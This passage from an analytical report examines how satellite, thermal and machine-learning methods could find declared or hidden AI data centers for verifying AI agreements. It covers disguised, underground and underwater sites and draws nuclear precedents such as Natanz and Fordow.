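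A similar dispute followed in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In late 2025 xAI brought in 27 turbines on truck trailers, totaling nearly 500 MW, to power Colossus 2, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. On January 15, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency clarified that such turbines need permits. Mississippi's regulators maintained that the Southaven turbines were temporarily exempt because they were portable.

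Reporters from the news organisation Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the turbines in late January (*We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*). At least 15 turbines were running nearly two weeks after the agency's statement, according to DroneXL (2026).

The Southaven count also gives a rough upper limit on power. Twenty-seven turbines with a combined capacity of nearly 500 MW average about 18.5 MW each, so 15 could supply up to about 280 MW. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power that month, so the turbines could have supplied much of the site's electricity. Their actual output could have been well below 280 MW if they were running at part load, or higher if the drone missed some.

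In both places, investigators already knew the address, could fly nearby and were looking at very hot machinery. The same was true when a thermal drone flew over DataOne's generators in Vineland, New Jersey. A hidden data center that took its power from the grid would not have hot exhaust stacks like these.

### Steady heat as a sign of a working data center

Servers run day and night, whereas most offices and shops use less power after closing time. Steady heat output does not mean steady temperature, however, so looking for places whose temperature stays steady over 24 hours is not a reliable way to find data centers.

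Hu and colleagues estimate that California's data centers gave off a nearly constant 5.5 to 5.7 GW of heat throughout July 2023. This is weak evidence that a single data center's heat output is steady, because the estimate comes from a model that appears to assume a flat daily profile for heat from the sites themselves. The figure also combines many data centers, so changes at one could cancel out changes at another. A single site's heat may vary when it pauses a training run for maintenance or gets more user requests during the day.

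Even if the heat output is constant, the cooling equipment gets warmer and cooler with the outside air. Here is a made-up but realistic example for a desert site whose chillers always warm the air by 10 °C:

| | Mid-afternoon | Before dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Outside air | 40 °C | 27 °C |
| Air leaving the chillers | 50 °C | 37 °C |
| Dark asphalt nearby | 65 °C | 29 °C |

The exhaust temperature falls by 13 °C overnight, as much as the outside air, even though the servers never slow down. Searching for a constant temperature would therefore miss this site. A better sign is that the chillers look cooler than the asphalt in the afternoon and warmer before dawn.

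The gap between the exhaust and the outside air is more useful than the temperature itself, but it also depends on the fans:

Temperature gap = heat removed ÷ (mass of air moved × heat capacity of air)

If the fans slow down by a third on a cool night and the servers keep the same load, the temperature gap between intake and exhaust air grows from 10 to 15 °C. If the load and the airflow both fall by half, the gap stays at 10 °C. The gap alone therefore can't show whether power use has changed. Power use is even harder to estimate from cooling towers, because much of their heat leaves as vapour and their surfaces may be only slightly warm.

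Many other places, such as refineries, steelworks, cold stores and computer chip factories, also give off heat all night. A bitcoin mine may be almost impossible to distinguish from an AI data center by temperature alone. The test would also miss some data centers, including those that discharge their heat into a river and new ones whose chips have not arrived. Amazon's standard buildings would also be hard to identify.

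No published study appears to have measured the detection rate or false-alarm rate of this test. Researchers could measure both by taking thermal images of known data centers, warehouses and round-the-clock factories at several times of day. HotSat-2 alone could take these images only at noon and midnight. SatVu hopes to have ten or more satellites, which could take images at more hours if the company spread out their orbits.

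Thermal images are more useful for checking whether a known building is running, which was the purpose of SynMax's flight over Microsoft's Fairwater site. An analyst can compare a new hall with an older one already in use on the same campus. If both have the same type of chiller, but only the older hall's chillers are warm on several nights, the new hall is probably idle. This comparison doesn't require exact temperatures, and the weather affects both halls equally.

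## Tests of automated search for data centers

According to 404 Media, Epoch AI accepts that it will miss data centers too obscure to appear in news stories, rumours or databases. Finding them would mean checking every large building in a country, which is too much work for people, so software would have to do most of it.

Work on such software goes back at least ten years. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, built a set of examples from 79 Landsat 8 scenes and trained a program to classify them. One of Buskirk's two methods measures how brightness varies around circles centred on a point, and gives nearly the same numbers whichever way a building faces. Landsat 8's colour pixels are 30 m wide, so each covers nine times as much ground as a pixel in Sentinel-2's sharpest bands. At that resolution, the program could use little except large roofs and their surroundings.

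### Clymer's classifier

The most informative test so far is of Joshua Clymer's 2025 data center classifier, a program that judges from images whether a place is a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, summarizes the results. The classifier found every site in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

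Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW. Their summary doesn't support the word "reliably", because it leaves out how many sites above 10 MW the classifier found. If the answer is ten, the true detection rate could easily be 80%. A standard formula gives the lowest rate that is still plausible after an unbroken run of successes:

Lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1 ÷ number of sites tested)

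At this rate, a perfect score would happen by luck one time in 20.

| Sites tested, all found | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

By the same reasoning, the true detection rate for such small sites could still be as high as 53%, even after four failures in four attempts.

The 10 MW limit is also imprecise. The four sites the classifier missed were the only ones below 10 MW, and the largest of them was 3.2 MW. The real limit could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 MW and the size of the smallest site it found. The summary doesn't give that size either.

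The missing false-alarm rate is a more serious gap. Clymer's classifier found every site above 10 MW, but so would a program that called every building a data center. The four misses show that the classifier was more selective than that, but not by how much. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody can work out how many warehouses and factories it would flag in a search of a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten mention no disguised buildings in the sample, and they warn that their detection estimates assume no deliberate hiding. People can also deliberately cause errors in image classifiers, a threat to satellite analysis that He (2026) discusses in *The emerging AI battlespace*.

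The two authors acknowledge relying on a single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that it is possible to detect a 10 MW data center, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. That is fair, but a government relying on an agreement would also want to know how often detection fails.

They attribute the result to cooling equipment. They say a 10 MW site usually has cooling towers or a large chiller plant, while a 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. But the type of equipment is not a dependable guide. The Stargate campus in Abilene, a site of hundreds of megawatts, also uses air-cooled chillers, but many more of them than a hospital.

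### How a wide-area search would run

A search for unknown sites would use free images first and sharp ones only for the best candidates, a division of work that Epoch AI already follows at known sites. It could run as follows:

1. The team collects images of known data centers and of buildings that resemble them, such as warehouses, cold stores and computer chip factories. Databases such as Data Center Map and Baxtel can supply locations, though the Federation of American Scientists notes that such lists vary in completeness and accuracy.
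2. Software scores every place in the country on free images with 10 m resolution. It looks for large roofs with paved or gravelled ground beside them, and joins neighbouring high-scoring pixels into a single candidate.
3. Software compares images from different dates and moves a candidate up the list if a field turned into bare soil and then into a large roof. Buildings older than the image archive go on a separate list, because the absence of change tells the team nothing about them.
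4. The team removes buildings whose use it already knows, including declared data centers.
5. The team buys sharp images of the best remaining candidates, and a second program looks for cooling units, generators and substations.
6. An analyst examines the places that still look suspicious, searches for permits and other documents, and may ask for a thermal image or an inspection.

The savings depend on how few candidates remain by the fifth step. If each sharp image costs $500, images of 1,000 candidates would cost $500,000. Images of 16,000 candidates would cost $8 million, about the price of photographing all of France once at the lowest rate per square kilometre.

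The scoring in the second step relies on the coarsest images. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Clymer, put the footprint of a 10 MW facility at roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 20 Sentinel-2 pixels, and a supermarket can look much the same. The cooling units that would identify the building as a data center are too small to see. If the software gives the building a low score, nobody will buy the sharper image that might have identified it. Clymer's result therefore might not apply to a search that starts with coarse images, even for sites well above 10 MW. A building like Khazna's in Ajman, which fills about 1,000 pixels, would be much harder to miss.

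The team could measure these losses by also buying sharp images of a random sample of the large buildings the software rejected. These images would cost more, but without them, a search that finds nothing could mean either that the country has no hidden data centers or that the software can't recognise them.

Small organisations can already do parts of the process. In February 2026, the Center for Progressive Reform's webinar *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* introduced open-source tools for acquiring and processing satellite images. Such tools help users collect images, which is easier than interpreting them.

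### Embeddings and AlphaEarth Foundations

Raw satellite images are hard to compare because the same roof looks different depending on the season, haze and the angle of the sun. An embedding is a short list of numbers, computed by a neural network, that summarises many images of a place and avoids much of this problem.

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that covers nearly all of the world's land and gives each 10 m square an embedding of 64 numbers for each calendar year. The model combines optical images with radar, laser measurements of height and other data. During training, it had to compress the observations of a place into those 64 numbers and then reconstruct the sensor data from them. This favours numbers that capture how places differ, including differences in how they change through the year.

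Google scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Two embeddings, a and b, can then be compared with one short calculation:

Similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆₄b₆₄

The result is 1 if the two lists are identical and falls as they differ more, to a minimum of −1. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 64, places with the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96. A third place with (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of 0 to the first.

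To search for data centers, an analyst compares the embedding of a known one with those of every other square in the country and looks at the squares with the most similar embeddings. France has about 5.5 billion squares. At 64 bytes each, a year's embeddings take up roughly 350 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The comparison takes so little compute that the analyst could repeat it with hundreds of different examples.

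One square covers only a small part of a data center, so a search that uses a square in the middle of the roof as its example will mostly return other roofs. Google says that embeddings can be added together to describe larger areas, so the analyst could average them over the whole site, including the chillers, gravel and substation. But an average discards the layout, and a warehouse next to a factory's substation might have much the same mixture of surfaces as a data hall with its own substation.

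An analyst can use the same formula to detect change by comparing a square's embedding in one year with its embedding in a later year. A low similarity means that something there changed, though in farming areas the change will often be a new crop. It would be better to look for squares that were unlike known data centers in the first year and similar to them in the second, which would rule out most fields.

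Brown and colleagues tested their AlphaEarth embeddings on 15 mapping tasks, such as identifying crops, tree types and changes in land use. In the tests with the most training examples, usually a few hundred per category, AlphaEarth's errors were on average about 24% smaller than those of the next-best method. The advantage shrank to about 10% with ten examples per category and about 4% with one.

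A search for AI data centers would have few examples too, because Epoch AI lists 96 sites and many share a design. The tests also used balanced sets of training examples and scored categories equally, whereas data centers are a tiny fraction of all buildings. When the target is rare, a method that does well on a balanced test can still produce too many false leads for an analyst to check.

No published study appears to have tested these embeddings on data centers. Google's *Introducing Custom Satellite Embeddings, powered by AlphaEarth Foundations* mentions that customers have used them to find agricultural facilities, which is more like finding data centers than mapping crops is, but it gives no error rates.

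### What a yearly summary misses

Comparing yearly embeddings can show that a building went up between 2022 and 2023, but not whether the roof was finished in March or October. The embeddings may contain some of that information, because the model has to reproduce changes within the year, but a researcher would have to train another program on construction sites with known dates to extract it.

A quick conversion of an existing building could be almost invisible. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the embeddings for 2023 and 2024 might differ noticeably where workers built the new substation, but hardly at all over the old factory's roof.

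Yearly data also arrive late. In mid-2026, the latest embeddings in Google's public dataset were for 2024. A search of them would have missed the Stargate site in Milam County, where builders began clearing land in September 2025.

In 2026 Google opened a private preview that lets customers choose the area and dates for embeddings, with intervals as short as five days. Monthly embeddings of a suspicious region could distinguish land clearing from roofing and would show a new site within weeks. Their resolution would still be 10 m, which is too coarse to show the site's chillers.

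AlphaEarth can produce an embedding for a short interval in which no satellite took a usable image, using images taken before or after it. This is convenient for tracking crops, but if one government accused another of building a secret data center, it would matter whether a satellite had recorded the roof or the model had inferred it. An analyst should always check the original images and their dates.

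### National maps of solar panels and wind turbines

Software has already searched satellite images of China for other kinds of infrastructure. In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, researchers from Peking University and Alibaba's DAMO Academy used an AI model to map 319,972 solar facilities and 91,609 wind turbines as of 2022. The model analysed more than 7.56 terabytes of high-resolution images covering 1,915 counties.

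The study shows that software can process sharp images of a huge area. Data centers are harder to recognise in such images than solar panels. Solar panels have to face the sky to work, so they are visible from above, whereas an AI data center's chips are under a roof and the software has to rely on indirect signs.

Solar panels also provide far more training examples than data centers do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WINSO*, labelled 166,473 examples of wind turbines and solar panels in images with a resolution of 0.5 to 0.7 m. They made the dataset because a shortage of carefully labelled images still limited reliable mapping. Developers of a data center detector can't get close to that number of examples. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, and most of those were not built for AI.

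The two tasks also differ in how much error is acceptable. If the Chinese map missed 1,000 solar facilities, its count would be off by about 0.3%, which would hardly matter to an energy planner. A search for undeclared data centers may have only one target, and missing it would be a complete failure. The owners of such data centers may also try to hide them, which solar farm owners don't do.

Solar sites and data centers also differ in size. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) uses quarterly satellite images to map wind and solar sites around the world and estimate when each was built. It is designed to find solar sites larger than 10,000 square metres, five times the footprint that Koopmanschap and Barten give for a 10 MW data center.

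### Searches for kilns and livestock farms

Some researchers have looked for industrial and farm buildings, which resemble data centers more than solar panels do. In *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.3 million image tiles from five regions of South and Central Asia, at about 15 cm per pixel. They compared several kinds of software and found that each had different strengths. Sparse and outdated ground records hampered them too, even though brick kilns are distinctive buildings and common in the region.

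*PRISM-CAFO* (2026), a study of large livestock farms, may be the most useful model for automated searches for data centers. Its software first finds individual parts of a farm, such as barns, feedlots, manure lagoons and silos. It then measures their number, area, orientation and relative position, and combines these measurements with other features of the image to classify the farm by type.

A data center version would look for cooling units, generators and transformers, much as human analysts do. It could use the number and position of chillers, which an average embedding loses. Its results would also be easier to check. If the software labeled 40 objects along a building's wall as generators, an analyst could open the image and see whether they were really parked trailers.

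Such a program could repeat the mistakes of the people who labelled its training images. Epoch AI originally mistook condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site, and software trained on that interpretation would tend to make the same mistake elsewhere. It would also have trouble with Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans.

### General-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models that accept both images and text could help with the last steps of a search. An analyst could give one a sharp image and a building permit, and ask whether the equipment in the image matches the permit. Unlike a specialised classifier, such a model can attempt this without training on thousands of labelled data centers.

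These models have improved a great deal since Clymer built his classifier in 2025, so a classifier built now might miss fewer than the four his missed. But better software can't recover every detail missing from an image. Where several small fans blur into one pixel, a model can only estimate their number from the size of the chiller.

No published study appears to have measured how often current models recognise a data center in a satellite image, or how often they mistake a warehouse for one. Labelled images of famous sites such as Abilene or Colossus may be in a model's training data, so a correct answer could come from memory. A better test would use sites built after the training data ends, with place names and coordinates removed from the images.

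### The missing test of a full search

The Federation of American Scientists' study relies on a human analyst, and its author considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Clymer's result is some evidence against this view, at least for large, undisguised sites. The maps of China show that the size of the area to be searched is no longer an obstacle. But nobody appears to have published a test in which software searched a whole country without being given the data centers' locations, and researchers then counted its correct detections, misses and false alarms. The Federation's caution is reasonable until someone does.

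*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used high-resolution satellite and aerial images to check known data center addresses, not to search for new sites. The researchers checked that each location fell on a building that could reasonably be a hyperscale data center, which was easier because the companies use standardised designs. Some images were out of date, some addresses could lead to the wrong building on a campus, and some new facilities might not have appeared in the images. A list like this could supply examples for training a search program, but its errors would carry over into the training and the test results.

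Standardised designs could also make test results look better than they should. If researchers randomly assigned half of all known data centers to training and half to testing, nearly identical Amazon buildings would end up in both halves, and the software could score well just by recognising Amazon's design. The owner of an undeclared site would have no reason to copy that design. A more revealing test would train the software on some companies' buildings and test it on those of others, or train it on American sites and test it on Chinese ones, where the substation and generators are often indoors.

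## Studies of hidden and disguised facilities

No undeclared AI data center on the scale of the largest known sites has come to public attention, so the evidence about hidden sites consists of engineering analysis and comparisons with other things governments have hidden, mainly nuclear plants. Nobody has publicly checked the analysis against a real case.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, because a million chips could fill ten clusters of 100,000. They think a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be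 difficult to conceal but can't rule one out, and they say concealment is under-investigated.

The most detailed study of any form of concealment is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, which James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser published in September 2026. More briefly, they compare underwater sites with underground ones and with data centers inside ordinary industrial buildings.

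### Inside an ordinary industrial building

An owner who puts AI chips in an existing factory, as xAI did openly in Memphis, avoids most of the visible construction. Teague and colleagues consider this the easiest of the three options. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, and nobody is surprised to see workers coming and going. Baker and colleagues expect a disguise to raise costs and require more accomplices, but they don't estimate by how much.

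A disguised data center still has to get rid of its heat, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious.

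Cooling towers are a much weaker clue at a large factory. In Dowagiac, Michigan, Hyperscale Data owns a former manufacturing building from 1972 with about 57,000 square metres of space. Data Center Dynamics reported that the company was converting part of it from bitcoin mining to high-performance computing. Cooling towers would not look out of place on a building that size. The American figures cover only commercial buildings, and cooling towers may be more common on factories.

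Electricity records can also help identify a hidden data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data center's demand is high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, bitcoin mines and many factories also have flat demand. An investigator would need the utility's help to see the records, and a government hiding a data center would be unlikely to allow that.

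Images can help distinguish these lookalikes from data centers, because most of them release heat differently or take in and send out different things.

| | Electricity use | Where the heat leaves | Deliveries and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center | Mostly steady | Chillers or cooling towers | Few after the computers arrive |
| Aluminium smelter | Nearly constant | Mainly vents along the roofs of very long halls | Ore and carbon in, metal out |
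| Computer chip factory | Nearly constant | Chillers, cooling towers and exhaust stacks | Gases and chemicals in, chips and waste out |
| Bitcoin mine | Steady, but some owners switch off when power is expensive | Fans or outdoor coolers | Few after the computers arrive |

A smelter would be a poor disguise for a data center because of the material a smelter handles. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 MWh of electricity, so a smelter that uses 100 MW produces about 170 tonnes a day. It also needs about twice that weight of alumina, the refined ore. Repeated images of a real smelter should show trucks or railway wagons, storage silos and stacks of metal. A supposed smelter that used 100 MW without this traffic would warrant inspection. Its heat would also look wrong, because only about half of a real smelter's electricity turns into heat, and most of that heat rises from pots of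 molten material at about 960 °C.

A chip factory looks more like a data center, but an owner who passed off a secret data center as one would attract inspectors under the kind of agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. In such an agreement, governments track AI chips from the factory onward and halt production at any factory they can't track.

Bitcoin mines are the closest match to AI data centers, because their heat looks much the same and they handle almost no materials. They are also common and large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The biggest reach 500 MW.

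An inspector could test an owner's claim that a site mines cryptocurrency without relying on the building's appearance. Baker and colleagues note that the results of mining are quick to check with near-certainty. If a site used 100 MW but could show only enough mining for 20 MW, the owner would have to explain the other 80 MW. This test needs the owner's cooperation, but a refusal would also be informative.

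A disguise also does not hide the project from the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the developer's list for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many construction and maintenance workers. However, a secret project could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of engineers such a project needs.

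### Underground

Putting a data center underground hides the building and can hide much of the outdoor equipment. Tunnel entrances and roads remain visible, as does whatever supplies power and removes heat.

The rock around the site can't absorb the heat for long. A data center that uses 100 MW releases about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ joules in a year. A cubic metre of rock takes up about 2.2 million joules for each degree it warms, so the volume needed to absorb a year's heat with a 20 °C rise is:

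3.2 × 10¹⁵ J ÷ (2.2 × 10⁶ J/m³ per °C × 20 °C) ≈ 72 million m³

Absorbing the heat from an underground site would take a cube of rock more than 400 m on each side. Heat travels only about 10 m through rock in a year, so the site would need roughly 7 square kilometres of tunnel wall to reach that much rock. In practice, air or water has to carry the heat out, and an analyst can look for the vents or the discharge.

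Excavating an underground data center also produces rubble that could show up in satellite images. At the estimated 2,000 square metres per 10 MW, a 100 MW site needs about 20,000 square metres of floor. If the halls are 6 m high, workers have to remove 120,000 cubic metres of solid rock, plus more for access tunnels. The rock from the halls alone becomes roughly 180,000 cubic metres of rubble once broken up. Piled 10 m high, the rubble would cover 1.8 hectares, or about 180 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image.

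However, a pile of rock doesn't show why it was dug up. Teague and colleagues note that a builder could pass the work off as mining or civil engineering, or use an existing mine. Using an existing mine might leave little new rock to see. Underground mines are also harder to detect than open pits, according to Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, a review of how to check nuclear agreements from a distance.

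The power supply may be a better clue. Teague and colleagues mention that a facility could use off-grid power, which would avoid a new transmission line. But if gas turbines supply that power, they have to release their hot exhaust into the open air.

Investigators might also listen for a site or measure its effect on the ground. Scher and Thiergart list geophysical sensing, such as recording vibrations, as one way to find hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a site this method could detect, and they point out that an owner can suppress the signals it depends on.

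Excavation adds to the cost of an underground site, but technicians can walk up to the computers and repair them, which is a great advantage over an underwater site.

### Underwater

An underwater data center consists of sealed steel capsules, or pods, on the seabed. A cable from the shore supplies electricity and data, and seawater carries away the heat. The facility has no chillers, cooling towers or large roof to photograph.

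The underwater data centers built so far are far smaller than an AI data center. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers on 240 kW off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and the company ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander has pods off Hainan with about 400 servers each, and a partly submerged site near Shanghai that was using 2.3 MW in May 2026.

Teague and colleagues considered whether a government could train a leading AI model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips would use about 70 MW. The rest of the servers and the network switches would bring the total to around 150 MW, and newer, denser hardware could raise it to 200 MW. At 2 MW per pod, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods on 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater pod has reached 2 MW. The cluster would need more than 600 pods of Natick's size.

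Power and cooling would be manageable, because existing submarine cables carry gigawatts and the sea can absorb the heat. The network would be harder to build. Copper cables between racks work only up to about 3 m and common optical ones up to about 50 m, so the pods' contents would need a very tight layout. Teague and colleagues think a determined government could solve this, and they see maintenance as the main obstacle.

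When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many don't require a repair by hand, but technicians regularly have to reseat connectors, clean optical fibres and replace faulty parts. In current underwater designs, they have to bring the whole pod to the surface to do this.

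Natick's servers failed about one-eighth as often as similar ones on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside the pod and the absence of people bumping into equipment. This is limited reassurance for AI training, because Natick had none of the graphics chips that AI uses, and Teague and colleagues don't expect nitrogen to prevent failures in optical links. A government could install many spare servers and connections, but only at high cost and with long delays.

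#### The heat at the surface

To find out whether a thermal satellite could detect such a cluster, Teague and colleagues estimated how much it would warm the water flowing past:

Warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

The heat capacity is about 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree. The mixing depth is the thickness of the layer the heat spreads through.

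| | Open coast | Calm water |
|---|---|---|
| Heat released | 200 MW | 150 MW |
| Current speed | 0.17 m/s | 0.005 m/s |
| Cluster width | 100 m | 300 m |
| Mixing depth | 10 m | 35 m |
| Warming | 0.3 °C | 0.7 °C |

Sea-surface temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins. Currents along open coasts are usually much faster than 0.17 m/s, which would keep the warming there below 0.3 °C, so Teague and colleagues consider thermal detection unlikely. But they estimate 2.4 °C of warming in the calm water of a lake or sheltered inlet in summer, when the heat may stay in a layer only 10 m thick.

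Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a Korean nuclear plant. But that plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and probably discards around twice as much heat, which is roughly 60 times the output of the largest cluster in the study. It also releases its warm water in one place at the surface, while the pods would release theirs from many points on the seabed.

The comparison with natural variation may make detection look harder than it is, because it suits a single image better than a long series. Averaging 25 images could reduce random variation to about a fifth, and a warm patch that stayed in one place might then stand out. But tides would move the patch, and coastal waters have lasting warm and cool areas of their own, so averaging might not work.

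Sound is slightly more promising than heat. Transformers hum at a steady 100 or 120 Hz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor could hear the cluster from about 5 to 20 km away. The sensor would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so someone would still have to confirm the source, perhaps with an underwater drone.

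#### The construction work

An underwater site is easiest to detect before it starts running. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables a cluster would need. Teague and colleagues assume a similar number of shipyards could make the pods. Optical and radar satellites can image the yards and ships. Ships also broadcast their positions, and radar can detect one that has switched off its transmitter.

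This approach could miss a cable that the builder laid before an agreement came into force, or as part of ordinary commercial work, because analysts might have no reason to suspect it. But ships would have to keep returning to the same place for repairs, so satellites would have more than one chance to spot them.

Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater cluster is possible, but that evading an agreement this way would be much harder than using an underground or disguised site on land. They accept that a finished land site may be easier to detect than an underwater one, but think the difficulty of hiding marine construction probably outweighs this. The maintenance problem strongly supports their ranking. Their comparison with land sites is less well supported, because they analyse only the underwater option in detail. Mauricio Baker and Aaron Scher, who have written about the same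 question, advised them, so the agreement among these papers is not fully independent.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow are the closest precedents for a government hiding a large technical facility from inspectors. Satellite images recorded the construction of both plants, but other intelligence drew public attention to them.

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, told a press conference that Natanz was a site for producing nuclear fuel. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images showing very large halls being built into the ground. The institute concluded that Iran was probably building a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February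 2003. Later images showed the halls being covered with earth.

The images of Natanz supported the exiles' report and helped correct their account of what the plant was for. But the analysts knew where to look, and they saw the halls while they were still open. An image taken a year or two later would have shown much less.

Fordow was harder to recognise because Iran built it in tunnels inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, a few days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it. American officials said their intelligence agencies had known of the site for years, though they did not fully explain how they found it.

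The IAEA then examined older commercial images and reported in November 2009 that they showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Some of the evidence had therefore existed for seven years, but outside analysts had not identified the tunnels as an enrichment plant. Iran said it had decided only in 2007 to use the site for enrichment, and the images could not show when the site's purpose changed.

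Glaser and Niemeyer write that remote monitoring has helped detect previously unknown nuclear facilities in Iran, Syria and North Korea. This fits the history of Natanz and Fordow if "detect" includes confirming a tip. Baker and colleagues add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

#### Where the comparison fails

A large AI data center should be easier to find than a centrifuge plant in one respect, because it gives off much more heat. Centrifuges use little electricity relative to their military value, so neither Iranian plant had to get rid of hundreds of megawatts of heat. Centrifuge plants also release very little material, and Glaser and Niemeyer describe a study in which they were the hardest type of secret nuclear facility to detect from samples of air, water and soil.

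Thermal satellites have also improved. In 2021 Glaser and Niemeyer wrote that the only commercially available thermal images from space had a resolution of about 100 m, and they expected no improvement soon. HotSat-2 now takes images at 3.5 m. A sensor that sharp could help spot warm vents at a suspected underground data center, which would give off much more heat than Fordow did.

In other respects, AI data centers are harder to identify than uranium enrichment plants. Inspectors can collect particles of enriched uranium with a cloth and identify them in a laboratory, sometimes long after enrichment has stopped, but AI chips leave no such trace. A secret enrichment plant is suspicious in itself, whereas thousands of data centers are legitimate, and a building can switch from ordinary computing to AI with few visible changes. An owner can also divide AI chips among several sites.

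Nuclear treaties also offer a legal precedent. In the 1972 SALT agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use deliberate concealment against each other's satellites. Under the later START treaty, either side could ask the other to open the garage roofs over its mobile missile launchers. A similar rule for AI could make hiding a data center a violation, even if inspectors never found out what the chips were doing.

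### Applied Digital's undisclosed site

A recent American project shows how quickly outsiders can find a large AI data center when its owner withholds the address. On January 22, 2026, the Dallas-based developer Applied Digital (2026) announced that it had started building a campus called Delta Forge 1. The company said the campus would have 430 MW of total power for up to 300 MW of computing equipment, but described the location only as a southern US market.

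Its chief executive, Wes Cummins, said, "We're not trying to hide anything," according to Tom's Hardware. The stated reason was to protect a small town that was not ready for national media attention.

The same day, a local newspaper article, *England negotiating with digital infrastructure firm* (Butler, 2026), reported that Applied Digital was behind a secretive "Project Lightning" on 672 acres (2.7 square kilometres) near Boyce, Louisiana. Butler relied on independent sources and on state records, which showed that the company had registered a new subsidiary on January 6. Another local outlet, Cenla Update, had already reported Applied Digital's purchase of the land in December.

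Butler didn't use the name Delta Forge 1, but a reader could have connected the two projects. Both were in the South, needed more than 500 acres and promised about 200 permanent jobs.

A public document gave an even more exact location. The local development authority, the England Economic & Industrial Development District, wanted to create a special district for the project and introduced a draft resolution on January 22. The main text of *Resolution No. 001-2026* (2026) refers only to "a Company", but the appendix gives the latitude and longitude of one corner of the land and describes its full boundary. The appendix also names Applied Digital, in an unfinished note saying that the company still had to supply details of a road.

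*Could Rapides Parish be home to Louisiana's next big data center project?* (Lowe, 2026) cited the land purchase, the new district and Applied Digital's job advertisements in nearby Alexandria as further evidence. By March 25, drivers on Interstate 49 could see a large white tent and freshly graded earth, according to *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (Rapides Parish Journal, 2026). Tax officials had reclassified the land from agricultural to industrial, and its assessed value had risen from about $257,000 to $25.3 million.

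The state agency Louisiana Economic Development confirmed the location in *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus*. According to Muller's *$3.6 billion AI data center campus planned for Rapides Parish* (2026), the announcement came on May 26, four months after Butler's article.

None of these reporters mentions using satellite images. A satellite would have recorded little in January, because site work began only that month, although the land survey dated from October 2025. Images would have become more useful as the grading spread, since the tract covers about 27,000 Sentinel-2 pixels. Even then, they would have shown a large building site without identifying its owner or purpose.

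Applied Digital made little effort to conceal the project. It bought land under a traceable name, advertised jobs and sought a tax agreement that involved a public hearing. A government building a secret data center could keep all such records out of public view, leaving analysts without the kind of evidence that led reporters to Boyce.

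## Calculating the chance that a disguised site is found

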